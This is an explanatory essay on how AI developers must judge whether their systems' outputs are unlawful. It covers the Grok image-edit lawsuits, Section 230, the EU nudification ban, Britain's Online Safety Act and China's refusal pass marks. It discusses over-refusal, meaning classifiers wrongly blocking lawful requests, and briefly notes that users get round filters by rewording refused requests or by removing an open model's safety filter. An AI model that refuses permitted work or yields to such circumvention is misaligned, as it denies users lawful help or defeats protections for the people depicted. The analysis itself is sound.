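# When AI developers must decide for themselves what outputs are unlawful

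## How companies came to judge legality

An AI developer is the company that makes an AI system available and controls its safeguards, which the EU's AI Act calls the "provider". Developers now have to judge whether their systems' output is unlawful, meaning that creating, possessing or distributing the text, image, audio or video breaks a law in the place concerned. Laws in the EU, the United Kingdom and China require developers, in various forms, to act on such output without waiting for a court. Because the volume is so large, developers use software for most of this work, usually a classifier, which is a model that scores how likely a request or an output is to belong to a forbidden category. Internet companies were judging the legality of their users' posts in the 1990s, before generative AI, and still do.

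### One edited photograph

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* summarises court filings in which a woman in South Carolina says she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X on 2 January 2026. The next day, she says, she found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had used it to generate and publish a new image of her. She and three others are suing xAI under pseudonyms, and their claims are still allegations. X users could tag Grok in a post, ask for an edit and get the picture as a public reply, and the plaintiffs say people were soon typing instructions like "Remove her clothes".

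No matter who typed the request, the image could be stopped only between the request and the reply, with no lawyer at hand and no way to ask the woman. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the company handles this kind of edit in stages (a system card is a developer's public account of a model's tests and safeguards). A language model first compares the written request with company policy and refuses it if it breaks the policy. A second model then examines the uploaded photograph and the instruction together, looking for a malicious edit. If the request passes both checks, the system generates the image, and the second model inspects it before the user sees it.

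All of those checks are for breaches of OpenAI's policy. The system card also discusses harm, but it does not describe a test of whether the picture would be illegal.

### Unlawful, against policy, harmful

The photograph shows why these words are not interchangeable, though people who argue about AI safeguards often treat them that way. Many places have an intimate-image offence, which covers creating or sharing a sexual or intimate image of a real person without consent, including an AI-made one. Whether an edit amounts to that offence depends on how local law defines "intimate", whether it covers creation or only sharing, and whether the person consented, which the image itself can't show. The same picture can therefore be lawful or criminal depending on the country and on whether the woman or a stranger asked for it.

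A policy violation is a breach of the company's own terms. The company writes those terms, can apply them worldwide, and can base them on things a classifier can detect, such as nudity in any edited photograph of a real person. That makes policy far easier to enforce than law, and also broader. OpenAI's list of what its image safeguards should protect against includes religious satire, which is lawful speech in the United States and much of Europe. Harm depends on what happens to people, so a cruel but lawful caricature may do a lot of harm, while a picture that insults a monarch may do none and still be a crime in countries that have such laws.

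In practice, developers use company policy as a stand-in for law. This is sensible as long as nobody infers from the results what is lawful. A refusal under policy is not evidence that the request was unlawful, and a low rate of policy violations does not show that a system complies with any particular statute.

### Notice and takedown

The practice of leaving companies to judge legality grew out of defamation cases in the 1990s, when American courts had to decide whether an online service was liable for what its customers posted. Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230* describes the two main rulings. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court declined to hold CompuServe liable as a publisher. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the court held Prodigy liable because it moderated its boards, which left companies that moderated posts worse off than those that did not.

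Legislators tried two remedies. One was notice and takedown, under which a hosting company is not liable for unlawful content it does not know about. A report may give the company that knowledge, and if the reported item is unlawful, the company must remove it quickly to keep its legal protection. Congress adopted this system for copyright in 1998. The EU adopted it for all kinds of illegal content in 2000 and kept it in the Digital Services Act of 2022.

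Under these statutes, the host in effect judges legality, though none of them appoints it to do so, because it has to guess how a court would rule on each reported item. EU law makes this a little easier, since a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. But a host that keeps an unlawful item may be sued, while one that deletes a lawful item usually only annoys a user. This predictably leads to over-removal, in which companies remove lawful content because they fear liability for keeping it, and researchers have measured the effect repeatedly. American copyright law offers a partial remedy by letting the uploader send a counter-notice, after which the host must restore the item unless the complainant goes to court.

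Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. It protects a service from most civil claims over its users' speech, even if someone has complained about that speech. When Kenneth Zeran sued America Online over posts he had reported to the company, a federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997, partly because making services liable once they were notified would push them to delete whatever anyone complained about. An American host can therefore mostly follow its own policy when deciding whether to remove a defamatory post, although it still risks liability if it leaves up a pirated film.

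### What changes when the company's own system makes the content

Notice and takedown requires an item, an uploader who wants to keep it up and a third party who has seen it, but with AI-generated content all three may be missing.

A third party depicted in an image can report it only if they know it exists. In the South Carolina woman's case, the image appeared in public, and she could report it. Another plaintiff in the same suit, who appears as South Carolina Roe, had no such opportunity. According to the filings that KQED describes, she alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images out of pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared them on X. She was told in February that he had been arrested. Most exchanges with an AI system are private in this way, so developers who wait for a complaint will often never receive one. This puts pressure on them to look for unlawful outputs themselves.

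The timing also changes, because a host examines an existing post, while a developer that refuses a written request is predicting what the picture would have been. Nobody can check that prediction afterwards because the picture was never made. The user can object to the refusal but has no finished work to defend, and rewording the request is easier than appealing.

Responsibility also depends on whose act the output is. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, contrasts two routes by which a fake image can reach X. If a user makes it with an outside tool and uploads it, X is a host with a strong claim to protection. If X's own chatbot produces the offending material, the company has itself supplied new information. Developers prefer to hold the user responsible. In its *CSAM guidance*, on child sexual abuse material, OpenAI tells businesses that build on its models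 that they must ensure their users obey the law. xAI went further in July 2026 and sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating such material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was then defending suits in which plaintiffs argued that xAI was responsible.

### Does Section 230 cover generated output?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, thinks many generative systems would qualify as online services under the statute's loose definition. The dispute is over the word "another". The statute counts as a content provider anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, and a company whose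 model composes a sentence looks at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch made this point in the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google*, according to Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told *Reason* that it doesn't cover ChatGPT's content.

The case for protection rests on the idea of a neutral tool. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site lost its immunity for questions that required users to state discriminatory preferences, but kept it for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", because whatever users wrote there was their own. A chatbot's prompt box is also blank. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers writing about advertising, set out the argument that the output depends on what the user types and that the tool works the same way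 whether the purpose is honest or not. The argument is weaker for a generative model than for a comment box, because the model adds words that the user never chose, and those may be the unlawful ones. Protection is easier to defend for a system that combines extracts from other people's pages, as a search engine does.

Cistulli fears that small companies could not survive the volume of litigation if Congress or the courts withdrew Section 230 immunity. Peter Henderson, a co-author of the research behind the Stanford HAI article, warned that the more a developer shapes its model's answers to make them safe, the more those answers look like the developer's own speech, and the weaker its claim to immunity. That would bring back the *Prodigy* problem, which Section 230 was meant to end.

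Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for northern California, applied the distinction in March 2026 in two cases about fraudulent share-tip advertisements on Facebook. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, covers both. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. Seeborg rejected the Section 230 defence in that case because the language, though inspired by the scammers, was "still the creation of Meta". He also rejected Meta's argument that only software had reviewed the advertisements, reasoning that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance.

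That last point matters to anyone who delegates legal judgment to a classifier, and so does the distinction Baran and colleagues draw between contributors and creators. A company that merely contributes to someone else's unlawful advertisement is normally liable only if it knew what was happening, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable without proof of knowledge or intent.

*Bouck* is still weak authority. Seeborg was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations to be true, his ruling binds no other court, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law pre-empted it. Other defendants have avoided the question. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, explains that a company that pleads Section 230 over a chatbot's words risks a ruling that denies it both that immunity and its free-speech defence. OpenAI beat a radio host's defamation claim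 in *Walters v. OpenAI* on ordinary defamation law. Character.AI, facing a suit over a teenager's suicide, did not raise Section 230 either, a specialist told Fortune (2025). Tran goes too far in writing that no one had materially raised the statute over AI-generated text, since Meta had done so in *Bouck* a few weeks earlier. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google over a chatbot's false statements about him, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she, too, relied on ordinary defamation precedents.

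It remains unsettled whether Section 230 protects AI developers, and the early signs are against them. Losing on this point has also become more expensive in the western states, where a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises the August decision that set this rule, *California v. Meta*. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from the statute. The White House's March 2026 policy framework, by contrast, advised against state laws that hold developers responsible for other people's illegal use of their models, as Tran reports. In any case, Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecution.

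Companies' legal immunity is much firmer when they block content. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate users' accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024). That case concerned users' own content. For a company that both hosts and generates content, though, the legal risk comes mainly from what it lets through.

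### Counting the mistakes

A developer's system can refuse, filter or remove a lawful output (a wrongful block, or false positive), or it can let an unlawful one through (a miss, or false negative). The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 requests to an image editor.

| | System blocks | System delivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output would be unlawful | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Output would be lawful | 42 (wrongful blocks) | 938 | 980 |
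| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are unlawful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are in fact unlawful, here 18 of 60, or 30%. This imaginary system catches 90% of unlawful requests and wrongly blocks only about 4% of lawful ones, yet most of the requests it blocks are lawful because the base rate is so low. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were unlawful and the system were just as accurate, precision would drop to about 4%.

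The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that overturn the original decision. Suppose ten of the sixty blocked users appeal and the company reverses four of those blocks. The reversal rate is 40%, although 70% of all sixty blocks were wrong. The two figures would match only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone blocked and the reviewers made no mistakes.

Developers publish some of these quantities and not others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company used prompts designed to provoke violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images (22.0%) breached policy. The safeguards caught 658 of them, which gives a recall, or share of bad items caught, of 96.1%. In the model's slower "thinking" mode, recall was only 87.5%, but the final outputs were about equally safe because only 6.7% of the images generated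 breached policy. Neither violation rate is a base rate for ordinary use, since the prompts were meant to provoke violations, and the test did not count wrongful blocks.

An earlier test measured both unsafe results and needless refusals. In an addendum to the system card for its GPT-4o model, OpenAI (2025) compared its image filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model. Adding the refusals raised the score for avoiding unsafe results from 0.969 to 0.975 but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 0.899 to 0.830.

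## What the law asks the developer to prevent

OpenAI decided for itself what its tests would count as a failure. Lawmakers in the EU, the United Kingdom and China have begun to take part of that decision away from developers, each in a different way. The EU bans certain AI systems unless they have adequate safeguards. The United Kingdom puts duties on particular kinds of online service, which include some chatbots but not others. China gives developers a test with pass marks. All three expect the developer to act before anyone complains.

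### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the EU forbids outright. Both entries have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

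Both entries forbid offering or using a *system*, so a developer does not break them merely because its system produces one bad picture. The developer has to judge its own product, but does not have to rule on the legality of every picture. Under a new paragraph 1a, the product is illegal in either of two situations.

One is that the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. This catches "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude, and no filter can rescue a product that its maker designed for that. Recital 12 of the Regulation does seem to leave room for services that make sexual images of consenting adults, since it expects a tool intended for intimate material to collect the depicted person's consent reliably and be able to prove it. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but cannot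 use them to override the articles.)

The other situation can arise with any image generator or chatbot, as Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, points out. Several conditions must all hold:

- The forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable result of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
- The output is reproducible.
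- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that the developer observes or that others report.

This misuse of a public photo editor is clearly foreseeable after what Grok's users did in January 2026. Whether it is reproducible is less clear. If a filter stops a forbidden instruction 499 times and lets it through on the 500th, a patient user can reproduce the result, but almost every attempt fails. The Regulation does not define "reproducible", so a developer cannot tell how often a safeguard may fail before the condition is met.

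The ban on using such systems is narrower. It applies only to deployers, which the AI Act defines as those who use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, and only when they intend to make the forbidden material. Accidental outputs do not breach it, even if the system should have had better safeguards. Someone who uses AI for personal purposes to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is not a deployer and is subject to criminal law instead. The AI Act therefore puts almost the whole burden for consumer products on the developer.

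### Which pictures count

To judge its product, the developer still has to know which outputs the law forbids, and much of the European Union's recital 12 explains where the boundaries lie. Intimate parts are mainly the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Realism depends on whether the face, voice or body is believable, even if the setting is absurd. A lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon therefore counts, even if the body looks nothing like the politician's own. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies do not count.

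The ban does not cover every offensive picture. For example, it appears not to cover an edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini, even if she strongly objects, because a partly nude picture is banned only if it reveals intimate parts or shows sexually explicit activity. She may still have a claim under national privacy or image-rights law, which the Regulation does not change.

A developer may also let users change the background of an existing nude photograph, add a caption or adjust the contrast, as long as the edit does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. A classifier that receives only the edited picture cannot apply this rule, because it has no original to compare the picture with.

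Consent is harder still, because it must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover that particular generation or manipulation. Posing nude for a photograph does not count as consent to a more explicit AI edit of it. An unusual exception lets doctors use such systems for a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. For child sexual abuse material, consent is irrelevant, and the only exceptions are for people with a legal defence, such as police officers and safety testers.

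### When safeguards are good enough

Recital 12 lists measures that a developer could use. Before release, the developer can clean its training data and train the model to refuse. While the system is running, it can check requests as they arrive, classify and filter content, and restrict what users may do. It can also look for patterns of abuse and give people a way to report bad outputs. These measures are options, and the recital does not specify how many a developer needs.

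The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they both align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. A developer can therefore install the same filters as its competitors and still fail the test if the filters do not work well enough. This could happen to the largest companies. Köver names OpenAI and Google as developers that block requests for nude pictures of a person, but adds that users can get round those blocks. The test covers such circumvention if it is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification. Rewording a refused request presumably meets both conditions.

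Article 5 also sets a stricter standard than the recital. It requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Developers will prefer the recital's version because every real classifier misses something, but the recital gives no number for what is sufficient. The word "demonstrably" means that a developer needs test results on file before a regulator asks, since one that never measured its misses would struggle to show that its safeguards work.

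The duty continues after release. If the developer sees people defeating a safeguard, or hears about it from others, it must take adequate corrective measures, as far as these are reasonable for that system. This is straightforward for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but much harder for one that has released an open model, which anybody can download and alter. Under the recital, what is reasonable therefore depends partly on how the model was released.

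Köver reports that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned legislators against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would hold back research and leave the market to the companies that already dominate it. According to Köver, the new rules address this by treating anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards as the maker of a new system, with their own liability. This protects the original developer only if the removal counts as a "significant technical modification". Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, could switch off its safety filter by changing a few lines of code. If a regulator considered that change insignificant, the original developer could be liable too. An open model's safest protections are built into the model itself, through its training data and refusal training, because a separate filter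 is the easiest part to remove.

In a press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced draft guidelines on how the bans work. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 8 January 2027, so developers have had to comply before the official interpretation is final.

### Is the standard too vague?

A developer could fairly complain that "reasonable", "adequate", "sufficiently" and "state-of-the-art" leave it guessing how a regulator will rule. A wrong guess can be expensive, but Article 5 penalises a developer only for inadequate safeguards, never for refusing to generate a lawful picture. The same imbalance leads hosts to remove lawful content under notice and takedown.

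The European Union argues in recital 14 that the prohibitions are justified limits on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and that they are "closely tailored". It reasons that the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, only edits that increase nudity or explicitness, and only material made without consent, and that developers whose systems have another purpose need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

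Most of this defence concerns which pictures the law forbids, and on that point it is convincing, because the definitions are narrow and unusually concrete. But the complaint about vagueness concerns how well a filter must perform, and the recital's only answer to that is the disputed phrase "reasonable and adequate".

The open standard has a better defence than the one in the recital. A fixed pass rate would go out of date as models and attacks improved, and developers would know when they could stop trying. A flexible standard also requires less of a small company than of a large one. And for this offence, excessive caution probably does little harm. If a developer refuses every realistic nude edit of a real person, doctors, artists and consenting adults will lose something, but few users will lose anything they needed. The same standard would do far more damage if legislators extended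 it to defamation or incitement, where unlawful and valuable speech look much more alike.

### Who enforces the European ban

No authority has to approve a general image generator's safeguards under these entries before launch. Supervision begins once the product is on the market, and the supervisor depends largely on who built the underlying model. If the same company or corporate group made both the AI system and the general-purpose model beneath it, as with ChatGPT, the European Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions for specially regulated sectors. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X, starting with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of those platforms.

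National authorities supervise the rest, including a nudify app that a small firm builds on someone else's open model. Köver describes national authorities as the supervisors and the AI Office as a coordinator, which is right only for this group.

National authorities are not equally ready. In Germany, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is responsible for enforcement, and Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

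The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding, impose fines and withdraw a system from the market. According to the European Commission, individuals and organisations can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court. The Commission's own first step, on the day the ban began to apply, was to use the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

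The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and the higher figure to all others. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined up to €700,000, and a company with a turnover of €2 billion up to €140 million. The maximum is largest relative to turnover for companies just too big to count as medium-sized. Companies that the EU calls "small mid-caps" get the lower figure for some other breaches of the AI Act but not for this one, so one with a turnover of €60 million could be fined €35 million, more than half its turnover.

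### Which chatbots British law covers

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social networks and search engines, and its duties on illegal content apply to a chatbot only if it resembles one of these. A chatbot is part of a "user-to-user" service if other users can come across what it generates, as with a public reply on X or a character that one person designs and others talk to. It can count as a search service if it searches more than one website or database. Services that publish their own pornography, including AI-generated pornography, must check users' ages, but that duty does not require them to judge whether a particular image is unlawful.

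This leaves out a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and makes no pornography. Even when the Act covers a company, the relevant duties may not cover all of its outputs. If the cases of the two South Carolina plaintiffs in the Grok lawsuit had arisen in Britain, the woman whose picture appeared in public could have pointed to the duties on user-to-user services. Those duties would not obviously have helped the other plaintiff, whose alleged images stayed private, although making such images of a child is a serious crime in Britain.

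A service within the Act must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Unlike the EU ban, the Act sets a test for assessing individual items. Under section 192, a company should treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the offender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

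For content made by a bot, the relevant state of mind under section 192 is that of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This works for a spammer with a thousand fake accounts. With a chatbot, that person could arguably be either the user who typed the request or someone at the company that runs the model, and the two would have very different intentions.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties by examining a company's systems and processes. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act requires companies to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when choosing safety measures, but it sets no limit on the share of lawful content they may block.

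The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, giving ministers the power to make regulations about "illegal AI-generated content". Ministers could use this power to close the gap for private chatbots without another Act of Parliament. The power does not itself oblige developers to block anything, so the regulations would have to set out the duty, the standard and the exceptions. The 2026 Act is coming into force in stages, and the official text still marks some of its sections as prospective.

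The British government has also turned to criminal law. Its bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools. Both proposals resemble the EU's test of intended purpose. They are well suited to dealing with people who make tools for abuse, but they give developers of general chatbots little idea how good their filters must be.

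Law firms disagree about whether the 2026 Act also created an offence aimed at chatbots. This matters to developers because such an offence could apply to a private chatbot even if ministers never used section 216A.

### China's pass marks

In 2023, China settled who counts as the producer of AI-generated content, a question American courts are still debating under Section 230. The interim measures on generative AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, treat a company that offers a generative service to the public as the producer, so the company cannot argue that its user was the real author.

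The measures forbid output ranging from calls to overthrow the socialist system to pornography and false information. When a company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide none, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

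Official standards turn these broad prohibitions into something a developer can measure. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, TC260-003, which listed 31 risks under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It required developers to build banks of test questions and set these pass marks:

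| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outputs avoid the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. It also sets pass rates for all three. The prefix "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that needs official clearance has good reason to meet it.

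The requirement in the third row has no equivalent in the European ban or the British Act. It prevents a developer from passing by refusing everything, and it covers subjects that a cautious company might well refuse to discuss, including China's political system, its history and its ethnic groups. It does not protect free discussion of these subjects, because an answer that repeats the official position counts as an answer, and one that criticises the Communist Party may fail the first test.

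Numerical thresholds make the developer's task clearer, but these are less demanding than they look. The developer prepares the question banks and may carry out the assessment itself, so the result depends heavily on how hard it makes the questions. The 90% mark is also an average across very different risks. If one kind of harmful output accounts for 5% of the sampled questions, a model can fail all of those questions and still score 95%, which would be a poor way to regulate child sexual abuse material. With small samples, the result also depends partly on chance. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of acceptable questions has about a one-in-ten chance of passing a 300-question test with a 5% limit.

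A model can also pass when most of its refusals are wrong. At the 2% base rate of the invented image editor above, a model that only just met both refusal standards would correctly refuse 19 of every 1,000 requests and wrongly refuse 49, so 72% of its refusals would be mistakes.

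## Turning an offence into a rule that can be applied

A pass mark of 95% is useful only once someone has decided what counts as a wrong answer. Statutes seldom settle that for a reviewer, let alone for a classifier, because legislators write offences for courts, which can call witnesses and hear the accused's explanation. A developer has only a prompt, an output, perhaps an uploaded file, and whatever it knows about the account, so it has to turn the offence into an instruction that can be applied using only that evidence.

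### Elements and presumptions

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), written for online services in Britain, is the fullest official attempt to turn offences into usable rules. Ofcom begins, as criminal lawyers do, by dividing the offence into elements. Most offences have a conduct element (what the person did) and a mental element (what they intended, knew or recklessly ignored), and many allow a defence. A developer can ask where evidence of each would appear. Some of it will be in the prompt or the output, and some only in a complaint or an account's history. If the developer would have no evidence of an element, the rule needs a presumption, a fixed answer that applies unless something contradicts it.

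For threats, Ofcom starts from a Scottish offence of threatening behaviour that would be likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm. The offence requires a particular state of mind, but Ofcom lets a service infer this if the message would alarm a reasonable person. The only specific defence is that the behaviour was reasonable, as when a creditor threatens to sue over a debt. The reviewer therefore only has to decide whether the message would alarm a reasonable person and whether it is a joke or a legitimate warning.

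Ofcom supplies similar presumptions for other offences. Posting extreme pornography is itself enough to establish the required state of mind. If someone reports that an intimate image was posted without consent, the service should infer that there was no consent and that the poster did not reasonably believe there was, unless other evidence suggests otherwise.

Legislators can make an offence easier to apply by defining it in terms of what an image appears to show. Helen Holder, a solicitor, sets out the British definition of a "purported intimate image", the legal term for a fake. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, appear to show an adult, and appear to show that person in an intimate state. A model can check these appearances without information about anyone's real age or how the user made the picture, but no legal wording can make consent checkable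 in the same way.

Ofcom also advises services to start with whichever offence is easiest to establish. A service that has found harassment need not decide whether it is also stalking, and one that has found a threat need not decide whether it is racially aggravated. The Scottish offence comes first because it is the broadest, and content can amount to it under the Act even when the poster, the service and the reader are all in England. A removal rule can therefore be much shorter than the list of offences it covers, although a service's risk assessment must still consider the more serious offences.

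Presumptions are risky when they rest on loose proxies. An advertisement for sex work looks much the same whether the person in it works independently or under someone else's control, and only the second is the offence. Ofcom points services to a checklist, developed by academics for the police, that scores advertisements for signs of exploitation. A phone number that recurs in different advertisements scores three points, as does a "high risk nationality", while poor grammar and emojis score one each. A moderator can weigh these signs against everything else in the advertisement, but a classifier trained on the scores could easily learn to flag migrants who write imperfect English. Ofcom warns that removing such content can make independent sex workers less safe.

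### How sure the company must be

The developer also needs to know how much evidence is enough. Under section 192 of Britain's Online Safety Act, in *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, the test is whether a service has "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of an offence and no such grounds to infer a defence. The service must apply the test to all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the service's size and on whether people, software or both make the judgement.

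Ofcom has so far given those two factors little effect. It assumes that even the smallest service can get the relevant information that an average one has, and it takes the same approach whatever technology a service uses, so a company can't expect an easier test because it relies on a classifier. For most threats, the available information means the message, enough of the earlier conversation to show its tone, and whatever a complainant has supplied. An outsider's opinion that something is illegal doesn't bind the service unless it comes from a British court. For some financial offences, though, Ofcom steers services towards the financial regulator's opinion because it thinks the law is too complicated for moderators.

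This test requires much less than proof in a criminal court. Suppose a man posts a nude photograph of his former girlfriend. To convict him of the basic sharing offence, a jury would have to be sure that she did not consent and that he did not reasonably believe she did. To remove the picture, a service needs only reasonable grounds to infer those things, and her complaint or a caption boasting of revenge would normally be enough. The service could therefore be right to remove the picture even if a jury rightly acquitted him. But if there is no complaint and no telling caption, nudity alone gives the service no grounds to infer a lack of consent, and the legal test does not require removal.

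Section 192 does not attach a probability to "reasonable grounds". On a literal reading, if the evidence reasonably supports both a criminal intention and an innocent one, the service has grounds to infer the criminal one and must act. But if the evidence also reasonably supports a defence, the content is not illegal. It can therefore matter a good deal whether Parliament made something an element of the offence or a defence. In the intimate-image offence, lack of consent is an element, while a journalist's reasonable excuse is a defence. Ofcom is less strict than the literal reading, asking services to make a sensible inference from the circumstances and accepting that they will sometimes be wrong.

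The OSA Network, a group that follows the Online Safety Act, notes that the crime lies in what somebody does with content, not in the content itself. It also records concern in the House of Lords that the inference test would lead to over-removal. In December 2024 Ofcom took the more hopeful view that clear guidance would make services less likely to remove lawful content out of caution. Guidance can reduce uncertainty about the law, but it is much less help when the facts are uncertain, such as whether two strangers are joking.

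Some laws use a different standard, whether content is "manifestly" unlawful. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A recital describes this as content that a layperson can see is illegal without substantive analysis. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which the EU act has largely displaced, gave large social networks 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts and generally seven days to remove other unlawful ones.

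This standard belongs on a different scale from the other two because it concerns how obvious the illegality is, while proof and inference concern the strength of the evidence. For example, a jury may be sure of a complicated fraud that no layperson would notice. The former girlfriend's photograph may meet the British test once she complains, but its illegality is hardly manifest, because nobody can tell from the picture whether she agreed. "Manifestly unlawful" is the safer model for fully automatic blocking, since it confines the machine to elements it can detect.

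Ofcom does little to settle whose intentions count when a chatbot produces the content. It describes a bot as software a person has programmed for a specific or predefined task, such as posting weather forecasts. That description hardly fits a chatbot that writes whatever its user requests.

### Sorting offences by what is missing

Offences differ widely in how much of the evidence lies outside the conversation. The table ranks them roughly on this basis and gives a presumption that a developer might reasonably adopt for each. Defamation and copyright infringement are often civil claims rather than crimes, but they present the same problem.

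| Subject | What the system can usually see | What is usually missing | A workable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse imagery | Sexual content, apparent age | The true age of a young-looking adult | Block if the person appears to be a child; ignore claims of consent |
| Intimate images | Nudity, realism, a photographed face | Consent, identity | Assume no consent without proof |
| Threats | Menacing words | The relationship, the tone, whether the user will send them | Assume fiction unless the prompt points to a real target |
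| Hate speech | The group attacked, the wording | Purpose, audience, local meaning | Assume that quotation and analysis are lawful |
| Defamation | A damaging claim about a named person | Truth, publication, harm | Do not assume falsity; examine evidence from a complainant |
| Copyright | Similarity to a work already on file | Ownership, licence, exceptions such as parody | Block only close copies of listed works |

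Child abuse imagery comes first because so little depends on context. The Youth Justice Legal Centre (YJLC) explains that British law applies whether someone generated an image from nothing or altered an existing one, and that possessing or distributing it is enough to commit the offence. Some cases still require judgement. The CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, lists a separate offence for drawings, manga and other non-photographic images of children. These must be pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene, which a classifier for photographs is not designed to decide.

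A company can also compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of a known abuse image and use it to block every later copy, because the image stays illegal whoever shares it. For most other offences, Ofcom tells services to treat a repost as new content and consider the state of mind of the person reposting it. For example, a journalist who quotes a threat word for word is not making that threat.

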